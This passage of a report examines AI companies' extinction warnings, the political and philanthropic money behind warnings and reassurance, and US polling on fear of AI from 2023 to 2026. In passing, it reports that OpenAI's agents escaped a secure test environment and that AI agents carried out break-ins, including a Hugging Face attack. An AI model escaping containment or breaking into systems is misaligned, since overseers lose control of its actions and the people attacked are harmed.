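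Anthropic also told investors that its warnings might harm the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company expected its public positions on safety to bring more criticism from powerful politicians, and perhaps investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and visa problems for its staff. Donald Trump had mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel". Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* cited a CNBC report that the prospectus would also list public hostility to AI and data centres as a key risk. Some of that hostility presumably comes from people who believed the warnings. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic's legal form requires it to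 balance their interests against the long-term benefit of humanity.

None of this prevented the largest share offering on record. On 19 November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, and the price rose 17% on the first day, the Associated Press reported. Within a week the shares had fallen below $83, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune. The sale shows that a company can raise money despite warnings of extinction, but not whether the warnings helped, because Anthropic's revenue had also been growing very fast and nobody knows what the shares would have sold for if Coxon and Hubinger had kept quiet.

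### Evidence that would separate sincerity from strategy

The most convincing evidence that a company believes its own warnings would be an act that cost it money and that it had no other reason to take. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon comes close. The company refused to let the government use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled it a national security risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors the fight could damage its reputation and drive away customers however the courts rule. This is good evidence that Anthropic will risk losing business over some of its principles. But those principles concern how governments use AI, and a company could hold them without expecting AI to escape human control.

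Delaying a powerful model because it might be dangerous would be more relevant. OpenAI did something like this in September 2026. The Straits Times carried a report that it had shelved a new model over safety concerns, and Fortune reported that it had paused training for a second time after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment. These decisions may have been expensive, but they followed an embarrassing attack on another company, and continuing as normal could have cost OpenAI even more. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue, and at times much of its commercial lead, for its mission. He would be more persuasive if the company published how much it gave up.

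Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. The right share is hard to determine, and some safety research needs little computing power. But one might expect a company that believes its technology could kill everyone to devote more to safety, and outsiders can watch whether the figure rises.

Internal documents would help most, because they record what executives tell each other in private. Researchers who examined Exxon's files found that its scientists had predicted global warming accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly emphasised doubt. Similar files from an AI company might contain a plan to frighten senators into passing a licensing law, or private fears worse than anything the company has published. Coxon says executives sound calmer in the press than in private. If so, they are more like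 Exxon than like a company inventing a danger to sell its products.

Musk's dispute with OpenAI, which he helped to found, has already made some internal documents public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. In January 2016, long before the company had a product to promote, Sutskever privately told Musk and others that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, because sharing the science could help someone unscrupulous to build an unsafe system.

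In the same email, Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI's founders were telling the public that openness would benefit everyone, and at least one of them also valued it for hiring. He could believe in the danger and still think about what would help the company. Amodei may be doing the same when he warns about AI and then tells new recruits which of Anthropic's safety practices to mention to its rivals.

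## Political spending and philanthropy behind warnings and reassurance

People who don't sell AI products also pay to influence what the public hears about AI. Charities fund researchers, congressional advisers and journalists, while political groups buy advertisements and spend on elections. By November 2026 both sides of the argument had spent tens of millions of dollars, and some of the money behind the warnings came from an AI company.

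### The Future of Life Institute's fortune

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, spent less than $500,000 in 2020, then received $670.5 million in contributions in 2021, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. Nearly all of the contributions were in Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency, and came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network. The tokens lost value before the institute could sell them all, but it still had $537 million at the end of 2021.

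The Future of Life Institute's tax return listed assets of only $6.3 million at the end of 2024. That figure greatly understates the institute's resources, because its accounts show that it granted $372.7 million to charitable organisations in 2022. Politico reported in 2024 that most of this money went to organisations governed by the same people as the institute. According to its *Finances* page, the institute spent $46.2 million in 2025 and used "funds functioning as an endowment" to cover what its income did not. Its spending that year included $26.7 million in grants to other charities and $5.8 million for media and outreach.

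In February 2026 the institute started a campaign called Protect What's Human. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) put the budget at up to $8 million and listed Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina as the first states. Cardinal & Pine (2026) reported that about $1.2 million of it paid for television, streaming and online advertisements in North Carolina. One advertisement praised the hands that built America and told viewers that "a machine can't take pride in a hard day's work". The campaign announcement also discussed lost jobs and chatbots' influence on children, but not extinction. The distraction claim does not fit this campaign well, because an organisation known for warning about existential risk was paying to publicise present harms. It may have chosen them partly because voters respond more readily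 to them.

The institute says it takes no money from large technology companies or anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence, and that Buterin, its largest donor by far, has no role in its decisions. Buterin's complaints support the claim about his role. According to *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, a short item from the cryptocurrency exchange BingX, he had expected the institute to sell no more than $25 million of his tokens, and he objected to its move into cultural and political advocacy.

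Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's five directors and a past donor, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The institute says he follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. The institute still published a condemnation of Anthropic in November 2026.

### Paying for researchers, congressional fellows and journalists

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been the most important funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, which was then still purely a non-profit. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start a centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and national security. It also gave the Center for AI Safety about $5 million in 2022 and $4 million in 2023, the year that group organised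 the extinction statement.

Much of this money paid for research that few people will read, but some recipients also address the public directly. In May 2025 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) announced plans for "emotionally resonant video ads", podcasts and work with online influencers.

In October 2023 Politico reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had helped launch the year before with nearly $3 million. Horizon pays the salaries of fellows who advise congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks on technology. Congressional offices have small budgets and few technical experts, so a free adviser who understands AI is very useful. Critics in the article worried that the fellows would draw policymakers' attention away from AI's present harms and towards the risk of extinction, and that this could help AI companies with ties to Horizon's donors.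 Horizon says that its funders don't choose the fellows or decide where they work, and that fellows hold a range of views.

Horizon's answer deals with direct instructions from donors, but donors can also have influence by choosing which kind of expert Congress can get for free. The same objection applies to industry funding. Two months later, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were helping to pay for other AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

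The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains early-career reporters and has paid them stipends of $50,000 while they worked at news organisations such as *Time*. Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute have funded it. Tarbell names its main funders and says they have no control over what its journalists write. The host newsrooms edit the reporters' stories. Tarbell also publishes the news site Transformer. Transformer's article *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* contains a disclosure about the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement the article reports on.

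Such a disclosure lets readers be more careful with a particular article, but it doesn't show which stories went unwritten because no donor was paying for a reporter. A better test of editorial independence would compare a few hundred articles by fellows with their colleagues' articles on the same subjects, and count how often each group quoted people who thought the risk was low.

This money makes alarm about AI easier to hear, and critics say it also manufactures the alarm. If one donor supports a think tank, a campaign group and a reporter's salary, a reader who sees warnings from all three may think that three independent groups reached the same conclusion. But funding someone who is already worried is different from causing the worry. Yoshua Bengio signed the pause letter two years before his non-profit, LawZero, started in 2025 with about $30 million from donors that included Tallinn,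 Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind about the risks of AI while he was employed by Google.

### Leading the Future and the case for light regulation

Much of the money on the other side goes through super PACs, American political committees that usually buy advertisements for or against candidates. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* explains that they can raise unlimited sums from people, companies and unions as long as they don't give the money to a candidate's own campaign.

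Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million in commitments. According to Fortune (2025), it said it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation", help China to overtake the United States in AI or delay the technology's benefits. It wants a single national law to override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave at least $25 million.

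How much the network has raised is unclear. In April 2026 it announced a total of more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but its three super PACs had reported only $75.8 million by July, Citation Needed found. Some of the difference may be unpaid pledges, and some may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules.

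The network's most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law and was running for Congress. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary. Some of its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software immigration agents use, even though Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is one of the network's backers (Texas Tribune, 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Voters learned very little from these advertisements about whether AI is dangerous. The network spent the money to change who writes the laws, and perhaps to frighten other legislators who were considering similar ones.

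Other industry advertising tries to change people's opinion of AI. Build American AI launched a $10 million campaign for a national AI law in late 2025. Around the same time, Meta spent $6.4 million on advertisements that presented its data centres as a source of jobs for small towns. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta also planned to spend $65 million on state elections, which is not counted in totals for congressional races. Companies' ordinary commercials may reassure people too, but they mainly aim to sell a product.

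### Anthropic pays for the other side

Public First supports stricter rules for AI. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded the network to counter Leading the Future. According to Gage (2026) in *The AI Factions*, Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's non-profit arm, Public First Action. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours regulation.

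According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic donated to the non-profit on the condition that its money not be spent on elections. This restriction is weaker than it seems, because if Anthropic pays for the network's other work, more of the other donors' money can go towards elections. The network spent about $15 million supporting Bores. Gage also lists Dream NYC, a smaller group on the same side. Its donors include staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, so some OpenAI employees were funding opposition to their own president's super PAC.

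Combined totals for AI political spending are misleading. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups before the elections. Its objection that a few rich donors can drown out ordinary voters is reasonable, but the total includes money from both Anthropic and Brockman, who paid for opposing campaigns. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) uses a larger figure, $250 million, but about $170 million of that came from the cryptocurrency industry.

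### Comparing the sums

| Donor or spender | Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin | Future of Life Institute | Unrestricted gift, partly an endowment | Most of $670.5 million in contributions | 2021 |
| Future of Life Institute | Protect What's Human | Advertisements for AI regulation | Up to $8 million | From February 2026 |
| Open Philanthropy | Center for AI Safety | General support | About $9 million | 2022–2023 |
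| Open Philanthropy | Horizon | Technology fellows in government | Nearly $3 million | 2022 |
| Andreessen and Horowitz | Leading the Future | Elections, light regulation | $50 million | August 2025 to November 2026 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | Elections, light regulation | At least $25 million | August 2025 to November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | Advocacy for AI rules, not elections | $40 million | 2026 |
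| Super PACs for light regulation | Congressional races | Supporting and opposing candidates | $27.9 million | To 6 November 2026 |
| Super PACs for stricter rules | Congressional races | Supporting and opposing candidates | $44.4 million | To 6 November 2026 |

The rows can't be added up, because some count the same money twice. For example, Andreessen's gift to Leading the Future may have paid for part of the $27.9 million that super PACs on his side spent. The rows also cover different kinds of spending, and a dollar spent on a laboratory experiment has much less effect on what the public hears than a dollar spent on television.

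In the last two rows, which are the easiest to compare, the side that wanted stricter rules spent about 60% more than the other. Gage took both figures from a tracker run by Transformer, which has ties to donors on the side favoring stricter rules, but the tracker relies on public filings. Stan reported that White's separate count came to a similar total, $79 million across 68 seats. The comparison leaves out super PACs' unspent money, including more than $20 million at Leading the Future, as well as non-profits' advertising and Meta's state campaigns, so it can't show which side spent more overall. It does show that AI's critics also had substantial funding.

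### Did the money change anyone's mind?

Leading the Future got little from its spending in the general election. It backed Republicans in three competitive races, and all three lost, including Darline Graham, on whom it spent $4.8 million in the South Carolina Senate race. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the group's winning candidates ran in safe seats. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* found that it had also spent about $1.3 million in the Texas primaries on two candidates whose races were never close.

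The other side's record looks better in large part because the Democrats had a very good year, gaining more than 40 House seats. Public First supported candidates from both parties. Gage reports that its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, as we would expect if party mattered more than the group's money. Two other groups critical of the industry claimed that all 11 of their targets had lost. Both had targeted the Ohio senator Jon Husted, so the 11 were ten people, nine of them Republicans.

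Even if one side's candidates clearly succeeded, that wouldn't show that its advertisements had changed what people think about AI. Experiments on other political advertisements suggest that they usually have small effects. In a 2020 paper, the political scientists Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported 59 experiments in which about 34,000 Americans saw either advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign or an unrelated advertisement. On average, a political advertisement changed people's rating of a candidate by about 0.05 on a five-point scale, and their voting intention by 0.7 percentage points. Most people already had firm opinions about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, so an advertisement about AI could have a larger effect. Neither side seems to have published a comparable experiment on its own advertisements.

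Spending may also draw attention to AI without persuading anyone. Bores told The Intercept that the money in his race "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He has a reason to present his defeat this way, but a race for one seat that cost more than $20 million attracted a lot of news coverage. If that coverage made voters think about AI regulation, Leading the Future's spending helped produce attention that its opponents wanted.

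Politicians also buy advertisements about worries that voters already have. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic campaigns and their allies advertised against technology companies, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. By some estimates they spent $60 million. Most of the advertisements were about data centres, the cost of living or political corruption, and fewer were about the dangers of AI. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wanted the strategy to succeed. But as it points out, campaigns poll voters and test their messages before paying to broadcast them, so the public's anger at the industry probably came first.

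## What opinion polls show before and after the warnings

Polls do not show Americans' fear of extinction by AI rising steadily with warnings from experts and company staff. Fewer Americans worried in early 2025 that AI would end the human race than in April 2023, before Geoffrey Hinton left Google. Worry then grew, mainly among liberals, and some of that growth came before the resignations of 2026. The results also depend heavily on what pollsters ask, with anywhere from 4% to 73% of Americans seeming to fear extinction by AI.

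### Concern about extinction from 2023 to 2026

The polling company YouGov has the longest series of comparable American polls. It asks how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) records the first answers, from 3 April 2023, when 19% of adults were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The table combines these two groups.

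| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned | Main warnings since the previous poll |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | Pause letter, published six days earlier |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | Hinton's departure; extinction statement |
| December 2024 | 36% | Resignations at OpenAI; *A Right to Warn* |
| March 2025 | 37% | First *International AI Safety Report* |
| June 2025 | 43% | No comparable letter or resignation |
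| September 2026 | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives | Superintelligence statement; resignations of 2026 |

The first poll covered 20,810 adults, and YouGov surveyed 1,989 that November. YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,112 adult citizens in June 2025, with a margin of error of about four points. Small changes, such as the one from 36% to 37%, could therefore be sampling error, but the fall from 43% to 36% is probably real.

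The earlier questions in the first poll could also have made people gloomier. Before asking about extinction, YouGov had asked about a pause in AI development and mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". After complaints on social media, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April. It asked about the end of humanity in general first, listed AI alongside eight other threats and moved the pause to the end. People could also answer that extinction by AI was impossible, and the 10% who did weren't asked how concerned they were. The result was again 46%, so the order of the questions doesn't seem to have inflated the first figure.

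YouGov's series began after the pause letter, which may have already raised concern. If so, the later decline was partly a return to normal. But concern did not rise after Hinton's departure and the extinction statement, and it fell during 2024, when several safety researchers left OpenAI and publicly criticised the company. Each warning could have caused a brief increase that faded before the next poll. Concern might also have fallen further without the warnings, as the novelty of chatbots wore off. Still, the series is hard to reconcile with the idea that concern built up with each warning.

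The increase between March and June 2025 is easier to explain as part of a general change in mood about AI. Over the same three months, the share of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, and the share who distrusted AI to give accurate information rose from 43% to 50%. People who become more negative about AI in everyday life may also report more worry about extinction without having heard a new argument for it.

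YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Liberals make up about a quarter of American adults, so their change alone would raise the national figure by about five points, to just over 50%, if nobody else had changed their mind. Because the comparison covers three years, one post on X can't explain all of the change. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) reported growing worry about AI, especially among the young, from a Pew survey taken in June 2026, more than two months before Jacob Coxon resigned.

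### Polls on a pause and on the extinction statement

In YouGov's poll of 3 April 2023, 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 13% opposed it. But YouGov told respondents in the question that more than 1,000 technology leaders had asked for the pause, and didn't mention anyone who disagreed.

YouGov therefore tested three versions of the question in its second poll, giving each to a randomly chosen third of the sample. The shortest asked only whether people would support a six-month pause, and 57% did, with 22% opposed. The original wording got 61% support and 19% opposition. The third version added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened enormously beneficial research. It got 60% support and 20% opposition.

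YouGov concluded that wording made little difference, but with about 330 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a difference of five or six points. The eight-point drop in support under the original wording in about a week is more striking. This may be because news of the letter was fresher during the first poll, or because different questions came before the one about the pause in the two polls.

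The extinction statement was also popular. In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, polled Americans on a version that added an opposing view, and 59% agreed with the statement while 26% disagreed. A poll of voters for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, put agreement at 70%. But agreeing that a risk should be a global priority requires no sacrifice from respondents and, as with the signatories, doesn't show how big they think the risk is.

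Rethink Priorities also asked Americans to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was around 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. A headline could fairly use either number, though readers would get a very different idea of public opinion depending on which one it used.

### The polls of September 2026

Several pollsters asked about extinction in the weeks after Coxon's post of 8 September. The first large American result came from an online poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September. The London company Public First, which is unconnected with the American political network of that name, conducted it for Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. In total,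 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Another 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent.

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes this result as terror, but the poll asked how large people thought the risk was, not how they felt about it, and "moderate" was the most popular of the three worried answers. A single poll also can't show that Americans are more afraid "now" than before. The 17% deserve some scepticism too, because anyone who really considered extinction almost certain would be far more pessimistic than Evan Hubinger, whose estimate of more than 10% made headlines around the world. The question was whether AI *could* destroy humanity, so some of them probably meant that it almost certainly has the power to.

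Quinnipiac University's national poll of adults, published on 30 September, found that a higher share, 73%, were concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival", including 38% who were very concerned. Quinnipiac's wording is much weaker than YouGov's "will cause the end of the human race". Quinnipiac also recorded almost no undecided answers, whereas about 13% were unsure in YouGov's first poll. Excluding them would raise YouGov's figure from 46% to 53%, so the weaker wording probably explains more of the gap than the undecided answers do.

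Asked to choose, 52% of people in the Quinnipiac poll were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They were also optimistic about what AI could do for science, and wanted to slow its development but not stop it.

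Other polls that month asked how fast AI should develop, and the results depended heavily on the options offered. Politico's poll offered a choice between pausing, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing because of the benefits. Respondents preferred a pause by 48% to 31%. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% chose slowing down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults held that view in an AP-NORC survey on 24–28 September. People who wanted AI to develop more slowly, but not to stop, had a suitable answer in the Quinnipiac and AP-NORC polls, whereas Politico's made them choose between pausing and continuing. Together, the three polls suggest that Americans want AI to slow down, and that perhaps a third want it to stop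 for a while.

To measure how Coxon and Hubinger affected public opinion, a pollster would need to ask the same question shortly before and shortly after 8 September. Quinnipiac repeated one question from March, and found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. This opinion barely changed over six months that included the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. But the question wasn't about extinction, and people may have become more afraid of that without expecting anything different from the AI they use at work.

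YouGov's results suggest a larger change. Its *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll conducted for The Economist on 18–21 September. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also found rising worry, and presented it as a response to that week's warnings. Neither report proves that the warnings caused the worry, because the public heard about them at the same time as actual break-ins by AI agents. Someone who became worried after reading about the Hugging Face attack may have been responding to the attack itself, whether or not they had also read Coxon's interpretation of it.

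### Why people can believe a warning and distrust the person who gives it

Many in the press have argued that AI companies exaggerate danger to advertise their products, but this view has less support among the public. In Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say. Only 26% thought the leaders were trying to make their products look more powerful or important.

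Respondents had to choose between belief and marketing, although a warning can be both sincere and promotional, as Michael Serazio argues. The 26% who chose marketing thought it was the better explanation, but more people may suspect that it plays some part.

Thinking that the leaders are sincere didn't make people trust them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 45% of respondents had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, and 3% had a lot. These results are compatible with Politico's, because someone can honestly believe that a product might kill everyone, keep building it, and seem unfit to be in charge of it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes this problem from the companies' side. If companies warn about catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". If they promise that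 today's AI will transform people's lives, many people compare the promise with their own experience and wonder what the fuss is about.

This distrust helps to explain why so many people want outsiders to supervise the industry. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. The companies' warnings have not made the public trust them to manage the danger.

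### Why liberals became more worried and conservatives did not

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to fear extinction by AI. By September 2026 there was a gap of 17 points. The size of the gap between the parties varies with the question:

- **At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity:** 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Donald Trump's voters (Politico).
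- **Development should pause:** 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters (Politico).
- **AI is developing too quickly:** 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (AP-NORC).
- **The risks of AI are very serious:** 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans (The Economist and YouGov).

Politicians may have caused some of this. Most people have little time to study AI policy, so they can reasonably take cues from a politician they generally agree with. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, who votes with the Democrats, was promoting an AI bill with the Democratic congressman Greg Casar. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, quotes a post by Sanders saying that AI's own builders "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". He also warned that AI could escape human control once it surpassed human intelligence. Sanders has long criticized large companies, but here he was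 asking his followers to believe what those companies' employees had said.

Conservatives heard conflicting messages from prominent Republicans. Trump dismissed the warnings about extinction. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that he opposed a slowdown because he was concerned that China would gain an advantage. Other Republicans, including Ted Cruz and Steve Bannon, had expressed alarm.

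The cues seem to have had limited effect. Despite Trump's dismissals, six in ten of his voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and slightly more wanted to pause development (44%) than to continue it (40%). Trump and Harris voters were also equally likely to call extinction almost certain. The parties disagree less about whether AI is dangerous than about how serious the danger is and what to do about it. We would expect roughly this pattern if people formed their own impression of the technology and took their views on policy partly from politicians.

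The partisan gap also opened before September. In March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned about the chance that "a technology" would end the human race. The question didn't name AI. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, and 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans picked AI. This doesn't show that Democrats were less worried about AI, because they had fewer choices left for it. 56% of them picked climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, and they also picked pandemics more often.

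Differences in AI use are a less likely explanation for the 17-point gap. YouGov (2026) found in March that 18% of very liberal Americans used AI regularly, compared with 28% of very conservative ones, and regular users tend to be more hopeful about it. But if regular users were 30 points less likely than other people to fear extinction, that 10-point difference in use would explain only 3 points of the gap. That assumption may be too generous, since YouGov found in April 2023 that 63% of frequent users worried about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used AI. Frequent users were probably younger, though, and adults under 30 were twice as likely to worry as those over 65.

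People's opinion of the president may matter more. In 2023 Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president, and liberals could expect his government to restrain AI companies if necessary. By 2026 President Trump was promoting AI and resisting a slowdown, which gave liberals a new reason to worry even if they thought the technology itself was no more dangerous. The figure for conservatives stayed at about 45% over those three years, perhaps because Trump's reassurance offset new worries about the advances and incidents of 2026.

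Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies and teaches reasoning, reports that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on people's overall concern about AI. Together, all the personal characteristics it examined explained only 8% of the differences in concern. But the overall score combined 16 worries, from inequality to the suffering of AI systems, so it could easily hide a political divide over extinction in particular. Conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination, even though political alignment had no significant effect on the overall score.

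### How wording changes the answer

The largest differences between polls come from the questions, not the years. Americans gave all of the following answers between December 2022 and the end of 2023:

| Question | Share who chose, named or worried about AI |
|---|---|
| Does AI pose risks to humanity? | 61% |
| How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 46% |
| Which of these threats are most likely to cause extinction? (up to three, from a list) | 17% |
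| Name three events that could cause extinction in the next 100 years (no list) | About 7% |
| Which one of these threats is the most likely cause of extinction? | 4% |

Slashdot's *AI Threatens Humanity's Future, 61% of Americans Say* took its figure from a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023. "Risks to humanity" can include mass unemployment or widespread lies, so someone could agree without expecting anyone to die. Yet the headline referred to "humanity's future", which most readers would take to mean survival.

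YouGov's question is narrower, but "concerned" is ambiguous. Someone could choose "very concerned" because they think extinction is likely, or because it would be terrible even if the chance is only one in a thousand. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine threats on the list. When people instead had to pick the most likely causes in August 2025, only 2% picked aliens.

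It seems many people will express some concern about almost any disaster a pollster describes. When YouGov asked Americans about human extinction without giving a cause, only 43% said they were concerned, but 66% were concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons. Logically, the second figure shouldn't be higher, since extinction by nuclear weapons is one kind of extinction, but mentioning a particular cause makes the danger easier to imagine. The same thing happens with AI, so the 46% figure for AI partly measures how people react to being given the idea. AI still ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change, and well above aliens.

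Polls that ask people to pick likely causes of human extinction from a list better show how AI compares with other threats. About 17% of Americans picked AI in 2023 and 16% in August 2025, while 55% picked nuclear war both times. So people were no more likely to pick AI more than two years after ChatGPT became popular. When Rethink Priorities allowed only one choice in 2023, an estimated 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war.

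Open-ended questions show whether people think of AI unprompted. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public more aware of existential risks, has asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. It counts answers such as "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology". About 7% named AI at first, 24% did in a later survey, and 34% did in 2026.

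This series started before the pause letter, unlike YouGov's, and has risen far more. The warnings may therefore have affected whether people think of AI more than how worried they are about it. Someone in 2022 who had never connected AI with extinction might still have said "somewhat concerned" when a pollster suggested it. By 2026 the same person might think of AI unprompted but be no more worried than before. We would expect this if news coverage worked mainly through agenda-setting.

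But the evidence is weak. The survey that found 24% had only 300 participants, which gives a margin of error of about five points. They were recruited through Prolific, whose users have much more experience of AI than the general public. Participants who named AI as one of three things that could cause extinction also didn't necessarily expect it to.

News stories often lose these distinctions. In autumn 2025, Android Central ran a headline that most Americans "think AI will destroy humanity one day", based on a Yahoo and YouGov poll. A few months earlier, only 43% had been even somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. On 10 September 2026, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked Britons a more balanced question, whether this was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". That wording mentions both possible answers and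 asks what people believe, not how they feel. Even so, someone who thinks the chance is 1% might reasonably give either answer.

### Why worry about extinction rarely becomes a priority

Polls suggest that many people who think AI will probably wipe out humanity still don't rank AI policy among their top concerns. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, an online magazine, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

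According to Jain, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues. That leaves only about 2% who did both, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. Among all other voters, about one in 18 put AI in their top two. These fractions are approximate because of rounding, but they are so close that expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to what people wanted politicians to work on.

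There are more charitable explanations than indifference. Some people may have agreed that extinction was likely without having thought about it much, as the results on aliens suggest. Others may sincerely expect AI to destroy humanity, but so far in the future that they still choose candidates based on issues such as food prices. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 51% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within the next thousand years, but only 18% thought so about the next ten.

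People can also think something is likely without worrying about it. In the same YouGov poll, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Many of them presumably thought they could do nothing about it. Some people may feel the same way about AI, which a handful of companies control and most voters have no obvious way to influence.

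Even a voter who was terrified of AI would have struggled to work out whom to support in the midterm elections. In the AP-NORC poll, taken only a few weeks before the elections, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Two-thirds disapproved of how Trump was handling it.

Yet about eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This is consistent with the 6% in Jain's poll for The Argument, because AP-NORC asked people to rate each goal separately, so they could call every goal very important. About as many said the same about protecting workers. The Argument let people choose only two priorities from everything a government does. Campaigners tend to quote ratings because they produce large majorities, but a ranking is more useful to a politician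 deciding what to spend time on.

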